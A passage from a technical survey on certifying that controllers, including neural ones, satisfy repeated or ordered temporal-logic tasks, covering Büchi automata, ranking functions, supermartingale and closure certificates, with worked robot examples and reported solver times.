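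All the legs must also use the same definition of unsafe. Suppose the left leg's controller was trained to avoid the right end of the corridor, perhaps because its designers wanted it to avoid every region except its own target. Its certificate is then at least α at the right end, where the leg has to begin, so the handover condition fails there.

### Risk that accumulates

For systems with random disturbances, a certificate may prove that each lap succeeds with probability at least 0.95, whatever state the lap starts in. The probability that n laps all succeed is then at least 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 0.49 for 14 laps, less than 0.01 for 100 and zero for an endless patrol. The robot may do much better than this, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

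A higher probability per lap only postpones the problem. At 0.99 per lap, the bound falls below one half after 69 laps. Guaranteeing 1,000 laps with probability 0.95 requires a failure probability of at most about 1 in 19,500 per lap. The value that the supermartingale conditions require on unsafe states would then rise from 20 to about 19,500.

An endless task can have a positive chance of success without being certain to succeed if the risk of failure keeps shrinking. Suppose a robot fails its first lap with probability 1/4, its second with probability 1/9, its third with probability 1/16 and so on. The chance that it never fails a lap is one half. Some risk remains however many laps the robot has completed, so success is not certain from any state.

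In a system with finitely many states, a run that succeeds forever almost surely ends up among states from which success is certain. Algorithms for finite systems can therefore find those states first and then maximise the probability of reaching them. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) shows that this two-step method does not always work when the states are continuous, using an example in which the probability of success is positive but no state guarantees success.

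### No limit on the wait

A requirement to visit a place infinitely often does not limit the time between visits. A robot that rests for one step after its first lap, two after its second, three after its third and so on still visits both ends infinitely often. Murali and colleagues use a run with ever longer gaps to show that a simple kind of recurrence certificate can fail to exist even when the system meets the requirement. The certificate must be bounded and must change by a fixed amount at every step between visits, which is impossible if the gaps grow without limit.

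Certificates for separate legs, by contrast, bound the number of steps in each leg. This gives a fixed maximum wait, which recurrence does not require. But the bound can be very loose for a learned certificate, so a useful deadline for each return needs its own proof.

Recurrence also does not determine how the robot divides its time or orders its visits. In *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives*, Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026) compare two 11-step routes for a robot that must gather data, recharge and upload infinitely often. Both routes spend the same share of time in each place, but the robot goes from the charger to the gathering area without uploading in between once per cycle on the first route and twice on the second. The second is better if gathering takes a lot of energy, but both satisfy the same formula.

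### When a simpler proof is enough

Many practical tasks end, as when a craft docks, a drone lands after surveying a field, or someone services a robot after 50 deliveries. If the number of legs is fixed, an engineer can build the handover regions backwards from the last leg. Risk still accumulates with each leg, but the number of legs is known.

Other tasks never end but only have to be safe, so their proofs need no argument about progress. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the example of a car whose position p must stay above 0. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds, and may choose any v with p + Tv > 0. If p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, for example, the car may drive towards the boundary at any speed below 20 metres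 per second. It cannot reach the boundary before the next decision, so p > 0 is an inductive invariant, and the proof covers unlimited time. A separate check must still show that a particular neural network obeys the rule.

Proving safety is enough if a system that stops making progress does no harm, or if a person will notice and intervene. The patrol robot with a charger at cell 0 can avoid getting stranded by keeping its charge at least as high as its cell number, and proving this again takes only an invariant. But a robot that never leaves the charger also satisfies this condition. If the robot's job is to keep checking a gas valve at the far end of the corridor, staying on the charger is dangerous, so the engineer also needs to prove recurrence.

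## How can an automaton make one-step checks work for repeated tasks?

No function can decrease throughout a lap that ends where it began, so a proof about a patrolling robot must let the function increase somewhere. The function may increase only when the robot completes part of its task, so the proof uses an automaton to record which part comes next.

### From a formula to an automaton

In linear temporal logic, the symbols □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") combine into □◇p, "p holds infinitely often", and, in the other order, ◇□p, "from some step on, p always holds". The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every step before then. With ∧ for "and", the five-cell patrol is the formula

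□◇(cell 0) ∧ □◇(cell 4).

A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. At each step it reads the labels of the system's current state, such as "at cell 4", and moves to another of its own states or stays where it is. Some of these moves are accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it makes accepting moves infinitely often. (Many definitions mark states instead of moves, which may require an extra state.) Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski (2014), in *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates*, rely on software that can translate such formulas into Büchi automata, although the automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

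The patrol needs two automaton states, "heading for 4" and "heading for 0". The automaton switches from the first to the second when it reads "cell 4", and back when it reads "cell 0". Both switches are accepting moves. The two switches must alternate, so a run with infinitely many of them visits both ends infinitely often.

The product system combines the controlled system with the automaton. Its state is a pair (x, q), where x is the state of the system and q is the state of the automaton. One step of the product is

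x' = f(x, π(x, q)),  q' = δ(q, L(x)),

where L(x) stands for the labels of x, and δ is the automaton's transition rule. The policy can use q as an input, which gives the patrol robot the memory it needs. The product is again a closed loop in which each state determines the next, so one-step conditions apply to it. The whole formula has become a single requirement, that the product visit its accepting states infinitely often.

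### The patrol repaired

Let the robot move right when it is heading for 4 and left when it is heading for 0, and let V be its distance from the current target. One lap looks like this:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

V falls by 1 at every step except when the robot leaves an end. The target then switches, and V rises from 0 to 3. The product has ten states, so the check takes ten comparisons.

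With the same V, the robot that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 fails the check, although it passed when we treated both ends as one goal. After this robot leaves cell 4, its target is cell 0. Its next step, from cell 3 back to cell 4, raises V from 3 to 4 at a state where V has to fall.

### The general rule

Write z for a state of the product, z' for the next state, and T for the set of accepting states. Every run visits T infinitely often if there are a set I, a function V that is non-negative on I, and numbers ε > 0 and M such that:

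- every initial state is in I;
- if z is in I, then z' is in I;
- if z is in I but not in T, then V(z') ≤ V(z) − ε;
- if z is in both I and T, then V(z') ≤ V(z) + M.

This holds because the first two conditions keep every run in I, where V is never negative. If a run visited T only finitely often, V would fall by at least ε at every step after the last visit and eventually become negative, which is a contradiction.

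The proof doesn't use M, but M limits the time until the next visit. If V is at most b on T, the next visit comes within 1 + (b + M)/ε steps. For the patrol, b = 0, M = 3 and ε = 1, so the bound is 4 steps, which is exact.

*Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) describes a version that needs only one function, called a Büchi ranking function. I is the set where this function is non-negative, and the function has to fall by a fixed amount outside T. The same scheme covers safety requirements. If a run enters an unsafe state, the automaton moves to a state from which it can never accept, and all such states must lie outside I.

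The invariant also replaces the handover regions that an engineer would otherwise have to guess. For example, the patrol robot has a 10-unit battery and a charger at cell 0. The invariant I contains the states where the charge is at least 8 minus the cell number when the robot is heading for cell 4, and at least the cell number when it is heading for cell 0. It also requires a full battery at cell 0. Each step in either direction lowers both the charge and the required charge by one. When the robot turns round at cell 4 with a charge of at least 4, it reaches cell 3 with at least 3, which is enough. With a 7-unit battery the check fails, because the robot would need a charge of 8 to leave cell 0.

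### Cutting the automaton's paths with barriers

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues combined automata with certificates differently, using only barriers. They start from an automaton for the negated formula, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification. Such a run must follow a path from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, then return to that accepting state infinitely often. It is therefore enough to show, for each accepting state, that either every path to it or every cycle through it contains a piece the system cannot follow.

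Each piece consists of three consecutive automaton states. Let Y₀ be the set of system states that allow the move from the first to the second, Y₁ the set that allows the move from the second to the third, and Y the set that lets the automaton stay in the second. If a barrier function is at most zero on Y₀, is positive on Y₁ and never increases while the system stays in Y, then no run can go from Y₀ to Y₁ while staying in Y.

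In one example, a run that starts in region X₀ must reach X₁ before X₂, and no run may ever go from X₂ to X₃. The automaton for the negation of this requirement has three paths to its accepting state. Solving two ordinary barrier problems is enough to block all three: showing that no run from X₀ reaches X₂ without visiting X₁ first, and showing that no run from X₂ reaches X₃.

Later work extended this decomposition to systems with random disturbances. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses it to verify runs of at most N steps, and *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) uses it to design controllers for such systems. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Interconnected Control Systems* (2020) lists the accepting runs of a Büchi automaton and splits them into reachability tasks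 in the same way.

The method is limited because a barrier proves that something never happens, whereas recurrence only requires that a bad situation not last forever. For example, the simpler task □◇(cell 4) has the negation ◇□(not at cell 4). An automaton for this negation waits in its first state and may move at any step to its accepting state, where it can stay only while the robot is outside cell 4. The path to the accepting state contains two automaton states and the cycle contains only one, so there is no triple to cut. The method therefore cannot prove □◇(cell 4), even though the patrol robot satisfies it.

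Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) explain in *Closure Certificates* that the approach treats the Büchi automaton as if it read only finite runs, so it tries to stop the system from ever reaching an accepting state. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call their own condition sufficient but not necessary. The problem is that the barrier lacks a quantity that counts down. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* instead attributes the problem to the barrier certificate comparing only a state and its immediate successor, but the check for the repaired patrol also compares only these two.

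Adding this quantity makes the negated automaton usable. The automaton may visit its accepting states only finitely often, so V must fall by ε at those states and must not rise anywhere else. In the example, let V be 8 while the automaton waits in its first state, and afterwards the number of steps until the robot next reaches cell 4, which is at most 7. V falls at every accepting state, and when it reaches 0 the robot is at cell 4 and the automaton cannot continue. *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) also develops barrier-style conditions for visiting a set only finitely often. If no single polynomial of a chosen degree is enough for such a proof, Oumer and colleagues search for several functions that together define the invariant.

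### Priorities and Streett pairs

An automaton whose transitions are nondeterministic in their timing is awkward to use in a proof, because the proof has to resolve or cover every choice. But no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise ◇□p ("eventually, p always holds"). Deterministic automata can handle all omega-regular properties if they use a more expressive acceptance condition.

One such rule is the parity condition. Each automaton state has a whole number called its priority, and the automaton accepts a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, the requirement might be that if a room is cold infinitely often, it is also hot infinitely often. Hot states then get priority 0, cold states 1 and all others 2. If the room is hot infinitely often, the smallest priority that recurs forever is 0, so the automaton accepts the run. If it is cold infinitely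 often but hot only finitely often, the smallest is 1, so the automaton rejects the run.

Under these priorities, the certificate V may rise at hot states, must fall by ε at cold states, and must not rise at any other state. If the room is hot only finitely often, V eventually stops rising. It can then fall only finitely many times, so the room is cold only finitely often.

A condition with more priorities needs a list of functions, one for each odd priority. At a state with priority 3, the function for priority 1 must not rise, and the function for priority 3 must fall unless the function for priority 1 does. At a state with priority 1, the function for priority 1 must fall, and the function for priority 3 may change in any way. Computer scientists call such a list a parity progress measure. Oumer and colleagues credit Dimitrova and Majumdar with using barrier certificates and ranking functions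 for temporal logic in 2014. When they design controllers, Murali and colleagues search separately for each set of odd priorities, first 1, then 1 and 3 together, and so on.

A Streett condition expresses the same range of properties using pairs of sets. A run satisfies the pair (A, B) if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. The room's requirement is the pair (cold, hot). A run must satisfy every pair in the specification, and each pair can have its own V. The patrol's Büchi condition is a single pair in which A contains every product state and B is the accepting set T.

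### Random disturbances and probability 1

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extended this rule to random systems. Their Streett supermartingale is a non-negative function V on an invariant of the product, and it satisfies three conditions on its expected next value:

- at states in A but not in B, it is at most V − ε;
- at states in B, it is at most V + M;
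- at all other states, it is at most V.

The pair then holds with probability 1. If a run visits B only finitely often, the permitted rises add up to a finite amount, so V cannot fall by ε infinitely often. A convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund makes this argument precise. The automaton must be deterministic here, because otherwise the product would contain choices as well as probabilities.

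A simple example shows why one certificate for the whole condition is better than separate proofs of its parts. A process starts at x = 0. With probability one half it then counts 1, 2, 3, ..., and otherwise it runs through the negative odd numbers. The specification is that x is even infinitely often or stays negative from some point on. Neither part holds with probability 1, so neither can be proved separately, but one of the two always holds. The corresponding pair has A = {x ≥ 0} and B = {x is even}. Let the certificate V be 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even ones. V falls at positive odd numbers, rises only at even numbers, and stays constant on the negative odd numbers.

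Another example shows what a search has to find. The system is x' = kx + w, where the noise w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the run starts at x = 100, and the controller sets k. x must never go below −1 and must eventually stay between −1 and 1. With k = 0.5, the automaton has one state for x still being too high, one for x being in range and one for failure. In the first state, V = x + 1 falls by at least 0.5 on average at every step. In the second state, V = 0, and the invariant −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 keeps x in range because the next value is between −0.2 and 0.55. The invariant excludes the failure state. The proof checks every possible automaton transition separately.

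Abate and colleagues ran their tool on eleven problems, which took between 0.09 and 29 seconds each. In one, a room must stay below 310 kelvin and, if it is cold infinitely often, must also be hot infinitely often. The tool took 28.6 seconds to find the controller, invariant and certificate together. Giving it a fixed safety override and an invariant in advance cut the time to 4.6 seconds.

In a problem closer to the patrol, the controller had one bit of memory, and the tool had to choose when to flip it. The specification was that if x is at most 0 infinitely often, it must be at least 100 infinitely often. The tool took 16.7 seconds to find a controller that adds 56 per step until x exceeds 112, then subtracts 1 per step until x is at most 102. Ignoring the noise, x never returns to 0 once it is high enough. This satisfies the formula, but an engineer who wanted the system to go back and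 forth would need to require both visits, as the patrol formula does.

Some systems satisfy a specification with probability 1 but have no Streett supermartingale. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a gambler who starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler may borrow without limit, but the coin is biased against them while they are in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever, but the expected time before the first debt is infinite. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall by ε on average at every step where the gambler is solvent, so the expected number of such steps would be finite, at most the supermartingale's initial value divided by ε.

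*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) closes this gap with certificates whose values are probability distributions instead of numbers. One exists for every Markov chain that satisfies its specification with probability 1, but Abate and Ichtchenko point out that these certificates are hard to construct automatically. Their own certificates use ordinary numbers and exist for every such chain with countably many states, which includes the casino but not a robot with a continuous position.

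### Proving a probability below 1

Proving each lap separately with probability 0.95 gives a bound of 0.95ⁿ for n laps, which shrinks to zero. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, avoid this loss by splitting the proof in a different way. They choose a set S of product states and prove two claims:

- with probability at least p, the run never leaves S;
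- with probability 1, the run either leaves S or visits the accepting states infinitely often.

Together these claims show that the run visits the accepting states infinitely often with probability at least p. The first claim covers the risk for the whole infinite run and the second adds none, so the bound stays at p however many times the task repeats.

Each claim has its own function on the product. The safety function V_safe defines S as the set where it is negative. It must meet three conditions:

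- V_safe ≤ η at the initial states, for some η < 0;
- V_safe ≥ 0 at states from which the automaton can no longer accept;
- wherever V_safe ≤ 0, it falls by at least ε on average at each step, and its possible changes lie within an interval of length R.

The probability of staying in S forever is then at least 1 − exp(8ηε/R²). The liveness function V_live is non-negative and, wherever V_safe ≤ 0, must fall on average by a fixed amount at non-accepting states and may rise on average by a bounded amount at accepting ones. An invariant again limits where these conditions apply. Henzinger and colleagues use automata that may make choices early in a run but become deterministic later, and both functions must meet their conditions under the same choices.

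The paper's main example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, adds a random number between −2 and 1 at each step, and stops moving if it ever exceeds 100. The task is to visit x ≤ 0 infinitely often. The certificate uses V_safe = (5/16)x − 9, which is below −8 at the start and falls by 5/32 per step on average. R = 1 is large enough to cover its changes. The exponent is therefore −8 × 8 × 5/32 = −10, so the walk stays in S, which here is x < 28.8, with probability at least 0.99995. For V_live, one can take x + 2 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It falls by at least 0.5 on average at positive x, and a step from x ≤ 0 raises it by at most 3.

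From every state at or below 100, the walk has some chance of climbing past 100, so a method that first looks for states where success is certain would find none. The split proof still works because the walk drifts downwards, which makes it less and less likely to climb past 100.

But this version of the safety condition rules out many patrols. V_safe must keep falling by ε on average for as long as the run stays in S. If V_safe has a lowest value, it cannot fall by ε from a state where it is within ε of that value. A continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a lowest value, so no continuous V_safe can work for a robot confined to such a region.

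The split itself does not need this condition. The gambler's argument used for reach-avoid supermartingales also bounds the probability of ever leaving S, and it requires only that the safety function not rise on average. But a robot with a 5 per cent risk of failure on every lap will eventually fail, so no certificate can help in that case.

Abate and Ichtchenko prove that every omega-regular property can, in principle, be divided into safety claims and claims that the run will almost surely reach certain regions that it never leaves. For systems with countably many states, this division gives certificates that come as close as desired to the true probability.

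### What the product costs

The automaton multiplies the state space by its number of states but adds no continuous variables. The certificate may need a different formula for each automaton state, and the verifier has to check the conditions for each transition. Henzinger and colleagues report that the size of their final solver query is proportional to the number of automaton states.

Their run times on two random walks show the effect. They proved on a laptop a probability of 0.9999 in every case. In the second walk, the tool also had to find a controller to counteract an upward drift.

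| Requirement | Verification | Controller and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Reach x ≤ 0 | 0.35 s | 0.39 s |
| Visit x ≤ 0 infinitely often | 27 s | 4.9 s |
| Keep x ≤ 100 until x ≤ 0 | 6.1 s | 19 s |
| Always keep x ≤ 100, and reach x ≤ 0 | 28 s | 47 s |
| Always keep x ≤ 100 | 29 s | 4.0 s |
| Reach x ≤ 0 and reach x ≤ 100 | 172 s | not reported |

The last requirement is no harder to satisfy than the first, since the walk starts below 100 and so meets the second half immediately. Proving it still took almost 500 times as long, so the form of the specification can affect proof time far more than the difficulty of the task does.

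These walks have only one state variable. The search also requires the dynamics, controller and certificate to be polynomial, at least piecewise, so that a solver can find the coefficients. Abate and colleagues likewise used piecewise linear systems and certificates. Neither group verified a neural controller, but the conditions do not exclude one. For each automaton transition, the required fall in V has the same form as in a reach-avoid certificate, so a neural network verifier could check it. Abate and colleagues suggest learned neural certificates as an extension.

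Reinforcement learning may already produce a suitable function. Many of its methods estimate a policy's value function, which is the expected total reward from each state when each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ < 1. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 at states in B and at states from which the run will never visit A or B again. The value function U is then at most 1/(1 − γ). They prove that W = 1/(1 − γ) − U is a Streett supermartingale if the policy satisfies the pair with probability 1 and the expected wait for a reward from any state in A but not in B is at most some fixed number H.

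For the patrol with γ = 0.9 and a reward at each arrival, W is about 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1 as the robot approaches its target, and then returns to 7.9. W falls and rises at the same steps as the distance.

The experiments used finite grid worlds, where a computer can solve for U directly. For a continuous system, a network would only approximate U. If the approximation is wrong by up to e at each state, the change in W over one step can be wrong by up to 2e. W is guaranteed to fall by only (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step, which is about 0.0006 for γ = 0.9 and H = 50. To be sure that W still falls, either the network's error would have to stay below 0.0003 at every relevant state, or a verifier would have to check the conditions on the network itself.

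## Do certificates on pairs of states do better?

Each certificate described so far assigns a number to one state at a time. For a repeated task, the proof must combine every kind of progress into a single function or rank several functions by priority. Certificates on pairs of states relax this requirement by describing which states can ever follow which others, so a proof can use several simple progress arguments at once.

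### Why progress arguments do not simply add up

Suppose a delivery robot carries n parcels and is d steps from the next address. At each step it either moves one step closer, which lowers d by 1, or hands over a parcel, which lowers n by 1 and resets d to the distance to the next address. Neither kind of step can continue forever by itself, but that alone does not prove that the run ends.

The conclusion is correct for this robot, but the argument is not valid, because it would also apply to the patrol robot that alternates between cells 2 and 3 forever. A relation is well-founded if no infinite sequence of steps can follow it. The relations "the distance from the right end falls" and "the distance from the left end falls" are both well-founded, but their union is not, because the patrol robot can follow it forever.

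In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko showed how to repair the argument. Each state must be compared with every later state, not just the next one, and at least one of the quantities must be lower at the later state. The patrol robot fails this test because two steps after leaving cell 2 it is back there, and neither distance has fallen. The delivery robot passes because n is lower at the later state if it handed over a parcel in between, and d is lower if it didn't.

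The repaired argument relies on Ramsey's theorem, which states that if every pair from an infinite set has one of finitely many labels, some infinite subset has the same label on all its pairs. Suppose the delivery run never ended, and label each pair of moments "n" or "d" according to which quantity fell between them. There would then be an infinite sequence of moments at which n, say, was lower each time, which is impossible. Labelling only neighbouring moments would not be enough, because a quantity that falls at one step may rise again before it next falls.

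Computing exactly which states can follow which is usually impossible, so Podelski and Rybalchenko used a larger relation, called a transition invariant, that contains all such pairs. If a transition invariant is disjunctively well-founded, meaning it is a union of finitely many well-founded relations, then every run must end.

The delivery robot also has an ordinary ranking function, 100n + d, which falls by at least 1 at every step if no address is more than 99 steps away. But someone has to find a suitable weight for n, whereas the argument about pairs uses n and d as they are.

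### Closure certificates

Murali and colleagues expressed transition invariants as inequalities in *Closure Certificates*. A closure certificate is a function T on pairs of states such that, for all states x and y:

- T(x, x') ≥ 0;
- if T(x', y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

By induction, T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever y comes later than x on a run. A negative T(x, y) therefore proves that y never comes later than x. The system is safe if T(x₀, u) is at most some fixed negative number for every initial state x₀ and unsafe state u.

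For the system that halves its state, T(x, y) = |x|/2 − |y| meets both conditions. It encodes the fact that every state is at most half as far from zero as any earlier state.

A third condition proves that runs visit a set F only finitely often. In the form that Murali and colleagues use in *Control Closure Certificates*, F may consist of several parts F₁, …, Fₚ, each with its own function Vᵢ that is bounded below and its own ξᵢ > 0:

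- for every initial state x₀ and all y and z in Fᵢ, if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then Vᵢ(z) ≤ Vᵢ(y) − ξᵢ.

Each Vᵢ may also depend on x₀. A run that visited F infinitely often would visit some part infinitely often, and that part's function would fall without limit. In the halving system, let F be the states with |x| ≥ 1 and let V = |x|. V is at least 0.5 lower at any later state in F than at an earlier one, so the condition holds.

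This is enough to verify any omega-regular property. F is then the set of accepting states in the product of the system with a Büchi automaton for the property's negation, so if every run visits F only finitely often, no run violates the property. For □◇(cell 4), V can again be the countdown to the next visit. Murali and colleagues also show that a closure certificate exists whenever cutting the automaton's paths with barriers succeeds.

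*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes closure certificates as more expressive than barrier certificates for such tasks. They are more expressive than barriers alone, but not more expressive than barriers combined with ranking functions. If a deterministic closed loop visits F only finitely often, let V(x) be the number of remaining visits from state x. V falls by 1 at each visit and never rises, so a certificate on single states always exists. The advantage of using pairs therefore depends on whether they allow simpler functions.

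### How much simpler?

Murali and colleagues prove that for any degree d, some safe system has a linear closure certificate but no polynomial barrier certificate of degree d. In one such system, every state moves to 0 in a single step, the initial states are 1, 3 and 5, and the unsafe states are 2, 4 and 6. A barrier must be at most zero at the odd numbers and positive at the even ones, so a polynomial barrier needs degree 5 or more. The linear function T(x, y) = −y works as a closure certificate because 0 is the only state that can come later.

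However, this example does not need pairs. T is simpler because it describes only what comes after the initial states, and an ordinary barrier has the same advantage if it starts from the second state of the run. B(x) = x − 1 then works.

Their first case study has a similar weakness. Its state x is the phase of an oscillator, a number between 0 and 2π. The search took about ten minutes and found T(x, y) = 10 − 4.094y, which does not depend on x either, while a linear program for a linear barrier had no solution. But runs start at a phase of at most 1.75, no step leads to a phase above about 2.16, and the unsafe phases begin at 2.44, so B(x) = x − 2.3 satisfies the barrier conditions. The linear program probably missed it because it replaced "if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0" with a stricter inequality, such as B(x') ≤ B(x).

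### When the gaps keep growing

*Control Closure Certificates* extends the method to systems whose actions are still to be chosen. At every state x, some action u must achieve T(x, f(x, u)) ≥ 0, and the controller may use any action that does. Murali and colleagues impose the second condition on every action that satisfies the first. If they instead required one action that works for every later state y, a solver would have to handle a longer chain of quantifiers, "for every x, some u, for every y".

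They then look for certificates that a run visits a set G infinitely often. The simplest version requires T to be bounded and T(x₀, y) to rise by a fixed ξ at each step from a state y outside G. If T is at most 10 and ξ = 1, no run can spend more than ten steps in a row outside G.

A run with ever longer gaps rules out this certificate. Their example comes from a short program that prints "a" once and then "b", "a" twice and then "b", "a" three times and then "b", and so on. A pendulum can behave the same way. If its controller keeps adding energy, approaching but never reaching the amount needed to balance it upright, the pendulum spends longer near the top with each swing and so takes longer to return to the bottom.

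A simple remedy is to use a function that is bounded only from below, such as the number of steps until the next visit. A search over polynomials or ordinary neural networks cannot find such a function on a closed and bounded region, because they are continuous and therefore also bounded above there. Murali and colleagues propose three other remedies.

**A decrease that depends on the state.** Over a gap of n steps, a function could fall from 1 to 0 by 1/n per step and so stay bounded. The condition therefore allows a different ξ for each state y outside G, together with a state w in G that the run may visit later. The solver has to find a w and a ξ for every y, then check all later pairs of states z and z' outside G. Some of these pairs have a visit to G between them, which Murali and colleagues recognise as a difficulty, but it is fatal to the condition as written. If a run leaves G infinitely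 often, the function has to fall by the same ξ infinitely often, so the condition can hold only for runs that eventually stay in G.

The second remedy adds a counter j to the state and increases it at each visit. The function has to fall only between states with the same j, and each j has its own ξ. This handles the growing gaps but adds an unbounded variable to the proof. A controller that used the counter would need infinite memory, so the same action has to work for every value of j.

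**A bounded counter.** The third remedy stops counting at a chosen number and reuses the last functions from then on, provided that later visits lead only to states already covered. The controller may use the counter, since the counter now needs only finite memory. This requires a separate T for each pair of counter values, so values from 0 to 3 need ten functions of type T and four of type V. The remedy suits systems whose gaps grow at first and then stay bounded.

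The case study models an overhead power line that swings in the wind, using two state variables. The controller has to bring the line back within set bounds and eventually keep it there. Murali and colleagues found cubic certificates, but the computer ran out of memory above degree 4. The automaton has three states, so T consists of nine cubic polynomials with 35 coefficients each, 315 in total. A certificate on single states would need three cubics with ten coefficients each.

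### Several functions instead of one

Two extensions keep the degree low by using several functions. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses a sequence T₀, T₁, …, Tₖ. T₀ covers pairs of states one step apart, T₁ covers pairs two steps apart, and so on, while Tₖ covers all pairs more than k steps apart. Each function has to be consistent only with the next one. To prove that the number of visits to F is finite, only Tₖ has to decrease between visits, because visits in the first few steps don't affect whether the total is finite.

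On a predator-prey model with three variables, a 492-second search found no single closure certificate up to degree 5. Three functions of degree 4 were enough, and finding them took 133 seconds. In a model of two cooled rooms, the temperatures had to stay in one region until they settled permanently in another. No single certificate up to degree 6 worked, but a 33-second search found three cubic functions that did.

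Oumer and colleagues also describe a linear program that uses sampled states and a Lipschitz margin instead of polynomial algebra. One of its conditions involves three states at once, so 1,000 samples could produce up to a billion constraints.

*Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* combines functions differently. Oumer and colleagues collect T₁, …, Tₖ in a vector **T** and require

**T**(x, x') ≥ 0 and **T**(x, y) ≥ A**T**(x', y),

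where A is a matrix without negative entries. If every component is non-negative at (x', y), every component is also non-negative at (x, y). Between two visits to F, only one component has to fall, and it may be a different one for different pairs. By Ramsey's theorem, this is still a valid proof.

In their vector version for single states, every component has to fall at each visit, because letting a different one fall each time would bring back the problem of the patrol robot. In both versions, someone has to choose A in advance, because searching for A and the functions together would no longer be convex.

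These certificates were tested on four systems. The tasks for the first two concern safety. The third task requires three coupled oscillators to leave certain regions permanently, and the fourth requires a predator-prey model to visit two regions and eventually settle in a third.

| System | State variables | On single states | One function on pairs | Several functions on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
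| Quarter-turn rotation | 2 | degree 5, 25 s | degree 5, 48 s | two of degree 3, 19 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | degree 5, 69 s | degree 5, 1,263 s | three of degree 4, 119 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 3 | two of degree 3, 50 s | none up to degree 4 | two of degree 3, 391 s |
| Predator and prey | 4 | two of degree 5, 210 s | none up to degree 4 | three of degree 3, 3,003 s |

Using several functions on pairs was clearly better than using one. But certificates on single states were faster in three of the four cases, by a factor of 14 in the last. The exception was the rotation, where the single-state certificate was a single barrier function, although vector barriers also exist.

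For the coupled oscillators, Oumer and colleagues replaced each sine with x − x³/6, so the proof's margins would also have to cover an error of up to about 0.0015 per sine term.

### The cost of twice as many variables

A polynomial of degree 4 has 35 coefficients in three variables and 210 in six. Lowering the degree can offset some of this increase. In the predator-prey model with four variables, a cubic on pairs of states has 165 coefficients, and a polynomial of degree 5 on single states has 126. But the condition on repeated visits can involve three states at once, x₀, y and z, so it can have three times as many variables as the system.

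None of the case studies in these four papers includes a neural controller. The systems either have no controller, set the heating with a simple formula, or choose from a short list of actions. However, *Control Closure Certificates* takes its simplest recurrence condition from a 2025 workshop paper by Wang, Bai and colleagues on systems controlled by neural networks.

The conditions allow a neural controller. The network appears only in the first two conditions, because the third compares values of T and V and involves no system step. But for a quadrotor with six state variables, the second condition covers 12 variables and the third up to 18. The single-state proof by Shi and colleagues already needed 154 million boxes in six dimensions.

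## What has been proved for tasks with an order or deadlines?

Researchers have proved more about neural controllers for tasks that end than for tasks that repeat forever. A task that ends may set several goals in a fixed order or give each goal a deadline. The evidence varies in strength. In some studies, a verifier has checked the trained network together with the dynamics. In others, a theorem covers a filter that corrects the controller's actions while the system runs, so nobody has to verify the controller itself. The remaining studies rely on simulated runs.

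### An ordered task as a graph of short trips

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, verified neural controllers for ordered tasks in systems with random disturbances. Their method, CLAPS, accepts any task that combines reach-avoid tasks using "do this, then that" and "do this or that". It turns the task into a graph, where each node is a region of states and each edge is a trip from one region to another that must avoid certain unsafe states. The system completes the task if it follows some path from the start node to the final node.

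CLAPS trains a separate network for each edge, together with a reach-avoid supermartingale, and searches for the highest success probability it can prove. The proof for an edge holds from every state in its starting region, so proofs for successive edges can be combined without a further check, and the probabilities along a path multiply. CLAPS works outwards from the start and records the best bound for each node. If a node's bound is below the required probability, CLAPS trains no networks for the edges that leave it, because further edges cannot raise the bound.

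The test used a building with nine rooms in a three-by-three grid, each one unit wide. At each step the robot moves up to 0.1 units along each axis, plus a random disturbance. It must get from the middle of one corner room to the middle of the opposite one without touching a wall. A network trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the team's 2022 method could not prove any success probability. With a limit of four hours per edge, CLAPS proved lower bounds for nine edges, ranging from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent. The best complete path has three edges, and multiplying their bounds of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent gives about 33 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, since none of the plotted runs along this path touches a wall.

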